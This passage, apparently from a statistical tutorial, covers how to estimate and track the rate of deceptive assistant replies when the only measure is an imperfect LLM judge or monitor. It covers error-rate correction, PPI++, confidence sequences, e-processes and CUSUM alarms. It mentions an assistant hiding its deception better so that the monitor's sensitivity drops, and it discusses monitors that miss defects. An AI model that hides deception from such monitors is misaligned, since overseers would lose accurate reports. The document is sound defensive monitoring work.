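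Suppose the operator estimates a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. Correcting the 2% flag rate with these values gives a prevalence of 0.01/0.79, or 1.27%, which is much closer to the true 1% than the raw flag rate is. The remaining error arises because the judge's true specificity in the running case is 0.988, and overestimating it by 0.002 raises the prevalence estimate by about a quarter.

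*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the raw flag rate overstates the true prevalence when that prevalence is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and understates it when the prevalence is above that threshold. For this judge, the operator's estimates put the threshold at a deception prevalence of 4.8%.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate to keep the metric simple. They correct it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the running case, the false-positive rate is half the measured rate, so the correction is necessary.

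### Uncertainty in the error rates

The operator has to estimate the judge's error rates from labelled replies. Suppose the judge flagged three of 300 honest replies and 80 of 100 deceptive ones. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the specificity of about 97.1% to 99.7%. At the lower end, the judge would flag 2.9% of honest replies, more than enough to explain every flag in the traffic, so the prevalence could be zero. At the upper end, the prevalence would be 2.1%. This range reflects only the uncertainty in the specificity.

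**The delta method** combines all the sources by treating the formula as a straight line near the estimate. For $n$ replies in the traffic, $m_0$ labelled honest replies and $m_1$ labelled deceptive ones, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $J = q_0+q_1-1$ is the denominator from before, known as Youden's index. The standard error in the running case is 0.82 percentage points. Uncertainty about the specificity contributes 76% of the variance, the flag count contributes 23%, and the sensitivity contributes less than 1%, because its term is multiplied by the square of a very small prevalence.

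The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors runs from −0.3% to 2.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends an adjusted interval, which first adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group, and about two flagged and two unflagged replies to the traffic. It then shifts the centre slightly and cuts off impossible values, giving 0% to 2.8%. In a simulation with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

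The bootstrap needs no variance formula. The operator redraws the traffic, the labelled honest replies and the labelled deceptive replies separately, which gives an interval of 0% to about 2.7% with negative values set to zero. The method can go badly wrong when the monitor's errors are rare. About 5% of the redrawn sets contain none of the three false positives and so imply perfect specificity. If the original labelled set had contained no false positives, every redrawn set would imply this, and the interval would omit the largest source of uncertainty.

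**Beta posteriors** avoid this problem. With the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a case to each count, the false-positive rate has the distribution $\text{Beta}(3.5,\,297.5)$. Even if the monitor made no mistakes on the labelled set, the posterior would give some probability to a specificity below 100%. The operator repeatedly draws the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, each from its own distribution, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each set of draws. In the running case, about 11% of the results are negative, and setting those to zero gives an interval of 0% to about 2.5%.

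None of the three methods can establish whether the assistant deceives anyone at all. More traffic would hardly help, because even with unlimited replies and the same flag rate, the delta-method interval would run from 0% to 2.7%. Its upper end rises to 3.3% when the operator accounts for flags clustering within conversations.

### Which replies to label

Since the specificity contributes most of the variance, most labels should go to honest replies. For a fixed total, the delta-method variance is smallest when

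$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \frac{(1-\theta)\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}{\theta\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)}},$$

which is about 19 in the running case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a simpler rule for judges with low error rates, $m_0/m_1 \approx (1/p-1)\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the false-positive rate divided by the miss rate. That rule gives a ratio of about 11.

| Deceptive and honest replies labelled | Standard error of prevalence |
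|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 0.97 points |
| 100 and 300 | 0.82 points |
| 33 and 367 | 0.77 points |
| 20 and 380 | 0.76 points |

The operator has to choose the ratio before knowing the error rates, but the exact ratio matters little once honest replies make up most of the labelled set. The paper suggests a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, but a judge with a specificity of 99% has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes on ten honest replies, so a pilot that small would usually miss its errors on them.

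Finding the deceptive replies is harder because they are so rare. If an operator looks for them only among replies the judge has already flagged, the judge's measured sensitivity will be 100%, since every deceptive reply in the labelled set will be one it caught. Examples written by engineers may not resemble real ones. Dobi and colleagues estimate the error rates from subsamples of the same random sample that they use for the metric. They warn that validation sets collected for convenience will misstate the error rates if risky items are also harder to label.

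The share of a scorer's positive labels that are right can depend heavily on which cases are checked. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to mark replies that made unsupported claims about them. For a neutral follow-up prompt, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were right in a sample with extra difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. The balanced figure comes from only 24 positive labels, but the difference is large enough to distort any correction that uses the wrong sample.

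An operator with a few hundred labels should also consider whether to use the judge at all. Readers could label a random sample of this week's replies and report the share that is deceptive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be more precise than this, assuming unlimited judged replies and a large labelled set:

$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{(1-\theta)q_0(1-q_0)+\theta q_1(1-q_1)}{J^2}.$$

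In the paper, none of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model replies, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task. The judge in the running case fails because the right side is more than twice the left. With a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, it would need a specificity above about 99.5%. A low prevalence makes the condition harder to meet because it reduces the variance of a simple random sample but not the noise from false positives.

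The main reason to use Rogan–Gladen is therefore that the operator can reuse the labels. The judge's error rates may still hold next week, whereas a random sample of this week's replies only gives an estimate of this week's prevalence.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the trusted labels instead of the flag rate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and PPI++ is their refinement. If readers label a random sample of the traffic, the PPI++ estimate is

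$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the deceptive share among the labelled replies and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's flag rates on the unlabelled and labelled replies.

Suppose the readers label 400 of the week's 2,000 replies and find five deceptive ones, or 1.25%. The judge flags ten of the same 400 (2.5%) and 30 of the other 1,600 (1.9%). The labelled sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious replies than the rest of the traffic, so the estimate should come down a little, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$.

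The original PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1, which reduces the estimate by the full difference of 0.625 points, to 0.63%. PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance. For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, this is

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled replies, $\mu_1$ is the share of flagged replies that are deceptive and $\mu_0$ is the share of unflagged replies that are deceptive. In the running case $\mu_1$ is 40% and $\mu_0$ is 0.2%, so $\lambda$ is about 0.32 and the estimate is 1.05%.

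Any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate from a random labelled sample, because the two flag rates are equal on average. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. As the judge approaches random guessing, $\lambda$ approaches zero and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the readers' labels. Rogan–Gladen divides by $J$, which also approaches zero, so its interval grows without limit.

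Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the lowest variance possible in this setting. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the labelled replies only to estimate the judge's error rates. If those replies are a random sample, the share that are deceptive is also an estimate of the prevalence, which Rogan–Gladen doesn't use.

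Applying their variance formulas to the running case shows how large the differences are with 400 labels. The last row uses stratified sampling instead, with labels for all 40 flagged replies and a random sample of 360 unflagged ones.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random labels | 0.86 points |
| PPI, random labels | 0.69 points |
| Random labels without the judge | 0.50 points |
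| PPI++, random labels | 0.43 points |
| All flagged replies and 360 unflagged ones | 0.31 points |

PPI is worse here than ignoring the judge, because most of the judge's flags are wrong and $\lambda = 1$ gives them full weight. PPI++ improves on the labels alone by only about 13%. Reading every flag is more effective, since the 40 flagged replies include 16 of the 20 deceptive ones. These figures are approximate because each random sample contains only about four deceptive replies. With so few, an operator should calculate intervals on the log-odds scale, as Chen and colleagues do, to keep them above zero.

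Chen and colleagues also compared the methods by simulation. Each run had 2,000 items, a true rate between 10% and 90%, and a judge with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. They labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the items and computed 90% intervals.

- The raw judge rate was badly biased in many settings, and its intervals covered the truth far too rarely.
- Rogan–Gladen still had considerable bias with 1% labelled. Its intervals tended to cover the truth too often because they were so wide.
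- PPI++ had close to the stated coverage, with intervals typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons labelled, the PPI++ intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the possible values. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reported Rogan–Gladen intervals 0.18 to 0.27 wide on other Chatbot Arena data, though it used a higher confidence level, 95%. The two papers used different models and judges, so the ratio of interval widths between methods in either paper shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Neither paper tested a property as rare as deception in the running case.

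### What each method assumes about the labels

PPI++ needs a labelled sample with the same prevalence as the traffic. Suppose the operator instead uses 200 deceptive and 200 honest replies. Half of the labels are positive, and the judge flags 40.5% of the replies, compared with 2% of the traffic. With $\lambda = 1$, PPI++ would estimate the prevalence as 50% + 2% − 40.5%, or 11.5%, which is far too high. Rogan–Gladen gives 1.27% from the same labels, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled set as on the traffic.

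*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated traffic with a true rate of 50% and labelled sets with true rates from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators it compared, including prediction-powered inference (PPI), only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if the labelled set comes from a different population, the only $\lambda$ that removes the bias is $1/J$. With that value, the method gives the same estimate as Rogan–Gladen, which in the example is 50% + (2% − 40.5%)/0.79 = 1.27%. The wide intervals therefore come from reusing labels from another population, whichever formula the operator starts from.

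Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the prevalence. An operator who knows the precision and sensitivity can estimate the prevalence by multiplying the flag rate by the precision and dividing by the sensitivity. For OpenAI's GPT-5 deception monitor, this gives 2.1% × 0.81/0.84, or 2.0%. The calculation is valid only if the monitor has the same precision in production traffic as on OpenAI's internal labelled set.

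Both methods extend beyond yes-or-no verdicts. For a judge that sorts replies into several grades, Rogan–Gladen replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to replies of each true grade, and inverts the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a simulation with six grades, in which 250 of 1,000 items belonged to one of the middle grades. The judge put 312 items in that grade on average. The correction reduced this to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. Six grades require many more labels, because the operator has to estimate a separate set of error rates for each grade.

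A continuous score, such as a probe's, suits the prediction-powered approach better. Chen and colleagues estimate the average true value at each score from the labelled data, then average these estimates over the traffic and correct for the remaining error. In their simulation with three possible ratings, all the corrected methods had valid coverage. When the relation between rating and truth was not linear, fitting a flexible curve gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line.

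### When the monitor flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations with five to nine customer turns each. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mistakes about what was in the customer's cart.

With a flag rate of zero, the Rogan–Gladen numerator is $q_0-1$, which can't be positive, so the estimate is zero or negative even if the operator enters a very low sensitivity. If the check can never catch these defects and never raises a false alarm, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the check flags nothing, estimating the true rate requires independent human data.

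An operator who knew the judge's sensitivity could still put an upper bound on the prevalence of deceptive replies. If the judge were known to catch 20% of them, no flags in 3,000 independent replies would put that bound at 0.1%/0.2, or 0.5%. The bound is useless when the sensitivity is near zero, as it was in the ordering system.

The judge in that system did detect defects, noting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its only categories were intent, brand voice and personalisation. The pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check reported 121 failures, but the assistant had stopped responding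 in all of them, so the 32% flag rate gave no information about the quality of the replies.

An operator who finds a suspiciously clean record should therefore run known bad replies through the whole monitoring system and count how many reach the dashboard. Testing the judge alone would have missed the fault in this case.

In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval of 6% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a sensitivity of about 20%, a system that reported defects in 10% of turns would have a true defect rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the specificity. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because they had not measured the specificity, and because they had counted recurring problems, while the formula needs the share of faulty turns that the check catches.

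The readers' labels can also be wrong. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 of the ordering conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Zhang and colleagues report that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. When the property is rare, even one such miss can noticeably change the estimate. If one of the three apparent false positives in the running case were a deceptive reply that the readers had missed, the false-positive rate would be 2 in 299, and the estimated prevalence would rise from 1.27% to 1.68%.

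### When error rates don't transfer

Rogan–Gladen goes wrong when the judge's error rates change, for example after an update to the assistant. If the sensitivity changes by $\Delta q_1$ and the specificity by $\Delta q_0$ while the operator goes on using the old values, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a bias of

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J},$$

where $J$ comes from the old values. This is a rearrangement of a formula by Fiedler.

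Suppose a new version of the assistant hedges more, and the judge mistakes some of this hedging for deception. If the judge's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the estimate for a true prevalence of 1% becomes 1.63%. If the new version instead hides its deception better, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, the estimate becomes 0.49%. Losing half a percentage point of specificity therefore shifts the estimate slightly more than losing half the sensitivity. If both happen together, the estimate is 1.12%, which is close to the true value only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

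To detect the first of these changes, a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 1.5%, with 80% power, readers would need to label about 7,700 honest replies from each version. A smaller check could easily miss it.

Fiedler measured the effect of using the same judge error rates for two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The table compares different estimates based on this judge's verdicts.

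| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than the raw verdicts, and the true difference fell well outside its interval. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. The PPI++ estimate had the correct sign, although its interval narrowly missed the true difference. Fiedler links this miss to the judge's poor quality, but an unlucky draw of labelled questions could also explain it, since PPI++ is unbiased over random draws even with a bad judge.

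Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. On biology, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against applying the same error rates to both models. On mathematics, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

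The obvious remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each prompt, but Crayton's results show that this takes many labels. Crayton compared a neutral follow-up, which asked the model to reconsider its answer, with a prompt that insisted the invented entity existed. The automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims in 39.7% of replies to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of replies to the insistent one, a difference of 11.3 points. Crayton then labelled 48 replies to each prompt and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each prompt separately. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data were compatible with the insistent prompt either reducing or increasing unsupported claims.

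The scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, although its overall F1 of 0.916 had seemed high enough to make correction unnecessary. This range could be due to chance. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 negative replies for each, and the insistent prompt had 28.

Labelling the replies directly worked better than correcting the flag rates. A reference rater labelled 300 matched pairs of replies to the two prompts, and the difference between the prompts was 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. The rater was another language model, so this result shows how far the scorer differed from that model's labels, which may be wrong.

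An operator comparing two versions of the assistant can do the same with human readers. For a single version, the operator can label the week's 40 flagged replies and a random sample of unflagged ones. Neither approach uses error rates from another model or month, but both need new labels every time. If the operator can't get them, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long replies, which helps if the change is in the mix of groups. Reporting the estimate for a range of error rates would also show how much it depends on the old labels. In the running example, a specificity of 98.5% implies a prevalence of 0.6%, and a specificity of 99.5% implies 1.9%.

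## Following a signal over time

An operator who recomputes the flag rate every week also has to decide whether it has changed. Testing each week's replies against the usual rate of 2%, at the 5% level, is likely to produce a false alarm within a year even if the rate never changes. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 52 independent tests is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a Python package, gives the general formula, $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ for $t$ tests at level $\alpha$.

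Testing the running total since January doesn't solve the problem. Successive totals overlap, so the tests aren't independent, but each test still adds a chance of error, as the simulation by Ameur and colleagues showed. The operator could instead run each of the 52 weekly tests at a significance level of about 0.1%, but the guarantee would last only a year and wouldn't cover extra tests between the weekly ones.

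### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the operator look as often as they like. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals $CI_1, CI_2, \ldots$ for which

$$P(\theta_t\in CI_t \text{ for all } t\ge 1)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the target quantity at time $t$. An ordinary interval promises this only for a single $t$ chosen in advance.

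Howard and colleagues give a simple formula for observations whose extremes are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

$$\bar X_t \pm 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}.$$

Because each flag is either 0 or 1, the operator can halve the width of the interval. After 2,000 replies, the 95% interval is the flag rate plus or minus 4.6 percentage points. If 40 of those replies were flagged, Wilson's fixed-sample interval would extend only about 0.6 points on either side.

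The simple formula sacrifices some precision, and Howard and colleagues recommend it only when simplicity is vital. Their normal mixture bound is narrower. For flags, its half-width is

$$\frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\left(\frac t4+\rho\right)\ln\frac{t/4+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}},$$

where the operator chooses $\rho$ in advance to make the interval narrowest at a particular sample size. With $\rho=61$, which suits about 2,000 replies, the half-width is 3.4 points. That is still far too wide for a rate of 2%.

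Allowing for repeated looks adds little to this width. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for a single look, already gives plus or minus 3.0 points. All three calculations allow for the largest variance a flag could have, $0.25$, which occurs when half of all replies are flagged. But at a rate of 2%, the variance is only $0.02\times 0.98$, or about $0.02$.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, estimate the variance from the data as it arrives. One of their intervals is

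$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iX_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\pm\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)+\sum_i v_i\,\psi(\lambda_i)}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

with $v_i=4(X_i-\hat\mu_{i-1})^2$ and $\psi(\lambda)=\frac14(-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda)$. Here $\hat\mu_{i-1}$ is roughly the flag rate before reply $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight that depends only on earlier replies. An unflagged reply adds almost nothing to the second sum when flags are rare, because it is so close to the running rate. With 40 flags spread evenly over 2,000 replies, the half-width is about 1.1 points.

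Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) offer another option, based on the central limit theorem. It needs weaker assumptions about the data, but its coverage is only approximate, and the approximation is least reliable when the operator has seen just a few flags.

### Building up evidence for an alarm

Often the operator needs only a warning if the flag rate rises above 2%, not an interval. Suppose a rise to 6% would be serious. A flag is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, and an unflagged reply is $0.94/0.98$, or 0.959, times as likely. The operator starts with evidence of 1, multiplies it by 3 for every flag and by 0.959 for every unflagged reply, and raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. For example, if the fourth flag comes at the thirtieth reply, the evidence is $3^4\times0.959^{26}$, or about 27, which is enough to raise the alarm.

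This running product is an e-process. By the standard definition, an e-process starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule decides when to stop (*CELEUS*, 2026). The null hypothesis here is that the flag rate is at most 2%.

The alarm's error rate follows from Ville's inequality, which has a short proof. If the next reply has a chance $p$ of being flagged, the expected multiplier is

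$$3p+0.959(1-p).$$

This equals 1 at 2% and is smaller at lower rates, so under the null hypothesis the evidence never grows on average. Now suppose the operator freezes the evidence once it reaches 20. Freezing it is the same as multiplying by 1 from then on, so the expected value of the frozen evidence $M_n$ after $n$ replies is still at most 1. The frozen evidence is at least 20 if the alarm has sounded and is never negative, so

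$$1\ge \mathbb{E}[M_n]\ge 20\,P(\text{alarm within } n \text{ replies}).$$

The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. This bound doesn't depend on $n$, so it holds however long the operator keeps watching. When the rate is a steady 2%, the actual chance is about 3.5%, because the flag that triggers the alarm usually takes the evidence well past 20.

If the rate really is 6%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of

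$$0.06\ln 3+0.94\ln 0.959=0.0267$$

per reply. Dividing $\ln 20$ by this gives about 112 replies until the alarm. Allowing for the overshoot past 20 raises the average to about 127, still less than half a day's traffic in the running case.

The choice of 6% affects how fast the alarm responds but not whether the 5% bound holds. At a true rate of 3%, the e-process built for 6% shrinks on average, because it grows only when the rate exceeds about 3.65%. An e-process built for 3% multiplies by 1.5 for a flag and by 0.990 otherwise, and takes about 1,400 replies to detect that rise. An operator who doesn't know what rate to expect can average several e-processes, such as ones for 3%, 6% and 12%. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that a weighted average of e-processes is itself an e-process, so the alarm threshold stays at 20. In the worst case, one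 of the three must reach 60 alone, which takes about 41 more replies at a rate of 6%.

The same idea produces a confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe it as betting against every possible rate at once, starting with one unit of money for each and ruling out a rate when the money bet against it has grown to 20 units. Bets against the true rate are fair, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever ruling it out to 5%.

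With yes-or-no flags, the operator can bet on a whole range of alternatives by averaging over a Beta distribution. After $k$ flags in $t$ replies, the money won against a rate $m$ is

$$M_t(m)=\frac{B(k+a,\;t-k+b)}{B(a,b)\,m^k(1-m)^{t-k}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $a=1$ and $b=49$, an average guess of 2%, the rates that survive after 40 flags in 2,000 replies run from 1.2% to 3.1%. A uniform distribution gives 1.0% to 3.5%. The distribution looks like a Bayesian prior, but a bad choice only makes the interval wider. The coverage holds as long as the operator chose it before seeing the data.

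| Method | Range for 40 flags in 2,000 replies | Valid at every look? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.5% to 2.7% | No |
| Howard and colleagues, simple formula | 0% to 6.6% | Yes |
| Howard and colleagues, normal mixture | 0% to 5.4% | Yes |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, variance estimated | 0.9% to 3.1% | Yes |
| Betting with a Beta(1, 49) distribution | 1.2% to 3.1% | Yes |

The best of these sequences is about 1.6 times as wide as Wilson's interval, a modest increase for being able to look at the data at any time.

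### One bet per conversation

The proof of the 5% bound requires each reply to have at most a 2% chance of a flag *given everything that came before it*. Replies in one conversation can violate this condition even if the overall flag rate is 2%. Suppose 2% of conversations contain ten flagged replies and the rest contain none. The first flag in a conversation makes the other nine certain, but the e-process still triples the evidence with each flag. One such conversation multiplies the evidence by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. If it is among the first 20 conversations, the alarm sounds, so the chance of a false alarm is at least 33%.

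The solution is to update the evidence once per conversation. Let $Y$ be the share of a conversation's replies that the judge flags. The operator multiplies the evidence by

$$1+2.04\,(Y-0.02).$$

The multiplier is 3 for a fully flagged conversation, 0.959 for a clean one and 1.98 for one with half its replies flagged. Its expected value depends only on the average of $Y$, so it is at most 1 whenever that average is at most 2%, however strongly the replies within a conversation are correlated. If conversations differ in length, the average of $Y$ is no longer the flag rate per reply, because a two-reply conversation counts as much as a forty-reply one.

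At a flag rate of 6%, the alarm now takes about 127 conversations to go off, or four to five days in the running case, if the flags fill whole conversations. If the flags are scattered independently, it takes about 45 conversations. The method is slower when flags cluster because the traffic then contains less information.

### Control charts and CUSUM

An e-process that has run for months responds slowly to a new problem. During an ordinary week with 40 flags, the evidence shrinks by a factor of about $e^{38}$. If the flag rate then rises to 6%, the evidence takes roughly 1,500 replies to recover and reach 20, or about 14,000 after ten ordinary weeks. Alarms based on a running average have the same weakness. GLIDE raises an alarm when the lower limit for the average since monitoring began exceeds a tolerated level, and according to its documentation, a long stable history delays the detection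 of recent drift.

Factories have long used control charts to detect sudden changes in production. A basic chart plots each week's count and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from the average. For an average of 40 flags a week, the standard deviation is 6.3, so the upper limit is 59. If the rate stays at 2%, the count reaches this limit about once in seven years. A rise to 6% produces about 120 flags a week and is almost certain to trigger the alarm at the end of the first full week. But a rise to 2.5% gives only an 11% chance of an alarm each week, so detecting it takes about nine weeks on average.

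A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, combines evidence from successive replies without letting it fall too far. It adds up the logarithms of the multipliers and resets to zero whenever the sum becomes negative:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln(\text{multiplier for reply } t)\right).$$

If the e-process falls below 1, it is reset to 1 before the next reply, so earlier good results don't offset evidence of a later problem.

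The drawback is that the 5% bound no longer applies. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator chooses how often false alarms should occur. The table gives approximate figures for a CUSUM that compares 2% with 6%, at 2,000 independent replies a week.

| Evidence needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
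| 20 | 1,300 replies | 90 replies |
| 115 | One month | 155 replies |
| 1,350 | One year | 250 replies |
| 13,500 | Ten years | 335 replies |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 86 replies to the detection delay. Small rises are still harder to detect. If a CUSUM designed for a rise to 2.5% is set to give one false alarm every seven years, as the weekly control chart does, it detects that rise in about four weeks, compared with nine for the control chart.

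These figures depend heavily on the baseline. One week's data can't distinguish a normal rate of 2% from one of 2.7%, the upper end of the Wilson interval. If the normal rate is 2.7%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 1,350 raises a false alarm about once a month instead of once a year. An operator should estimate the baseline from many weeks of data before setting the threshold. When replies are correlated, the operator should also update the CUSUM once per conversation instead of once per reply.

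### Several signals at once

If the operator tracks flags separately for 20 topics, each with its own e-process and a threshold of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64% when the topics are independent. Raising every threshold to 400 limits that chance to 5%, since each topic then contributes at most 0.25%. If a topic's flag rate rises to 6%, the higher threshold delays the alarm by about 112 more replies on that topic.

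Raising an alarm when the average of the 20 e-processes reaches 20 is at least as fast. One topic at 400 is enough to bring the average to 20, and so are five topics at 80. Polson and colleagues prove that the average remains an e-process even if the signals aren't independent, which matters when a probe and a judge score the same replies.

An alarm from the average doesn't identify which topics have changed. The operator can name every topic whose evidence has reached 400 and stay within the 5% error rate. A rule called e-BH allows a longer list by controlling a different error, the expected share of false entries on the list. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ topics with the most evidence each have at least $400/k$, and lists those topics. If five topics have evidence of 80 or more, for example, the operator can list all five. Every listed topic has evidence $M\ge 400/k$, so its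 share of the list, $1/k$, is at most $M/400$. The expected total share of topics that haven't changed is then at most $20/400$, or 5%.

Topic-level monitoring shouldn't replace an overall signal. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares an overall confidence sequence computed from pooled data with one assembled from separate sequences for each group. With $J$ equally common groups and similar variances, the assembled interval is at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide, or at least four times as wide for 16 topics. An operator who needs both overall and topic-level signals should compute the overall sequence directly and divide the error budget between it and the topic sequences.

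### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A fixed baseline of 2% poorly describes traffic that changes predictably. If the normal flag rate is 1.6% on weekdays and 3% at weekends, the weekly average is 2%, but an e-process that tests 2% against 3% tends to gain evidence for 3% every weekend, even when nothing unusual has happened. The operator can instead predict each outcome and check whether the predictions remain accurate.

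Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, develop such a check. "Alignment" there means the fit between a probabilistic model's predictions and what happens, not whether an AI system has acceptable goals. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state of a system. The monitor observes the next state and scores the prediction, for example with a version of the Brier score. It then reports a confidence sequence for the average expected score so far. For scores with a range of $\sigma$, the half-width is

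$$\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,N_tg+1.76\,\sigma^2g^2}+1.33\,\sigma g}{t},\qquad g=2\ln\frac{\pi\ln N_t}{\sqrt6}+\ln\frac2\delta,$$

where $N_t$ is the sum of squared differences between each score and the previous average, and $\delta$ is the allowed error probability.

Applying the formula directly to 40 flags in 2,000 replies gives an interval of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. This is wider than the 1.1 points from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, but their interval assumes that the rate stays the same. The wider interval covers the average rate so far even if the rate has been changing.

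Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on eight Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the present one. They distorted the true transition probabilities either by adding random noise or by inverting them so that likely transitions became unlikely. A second version of the monitor compared each distorted model with four references, ranging from the exact probabilities to a uniform guess. The results are averages over five runs of up to 1,000 steps.

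The monitor flagged the inverted models as worse than every reference after 29 to 78 observations. Noise was harder to detect. The monitor flagged the noisy model as worse than the exact probabilities in five of the eight chains, after 71 to 105 observations, but reached no decision in the other three.

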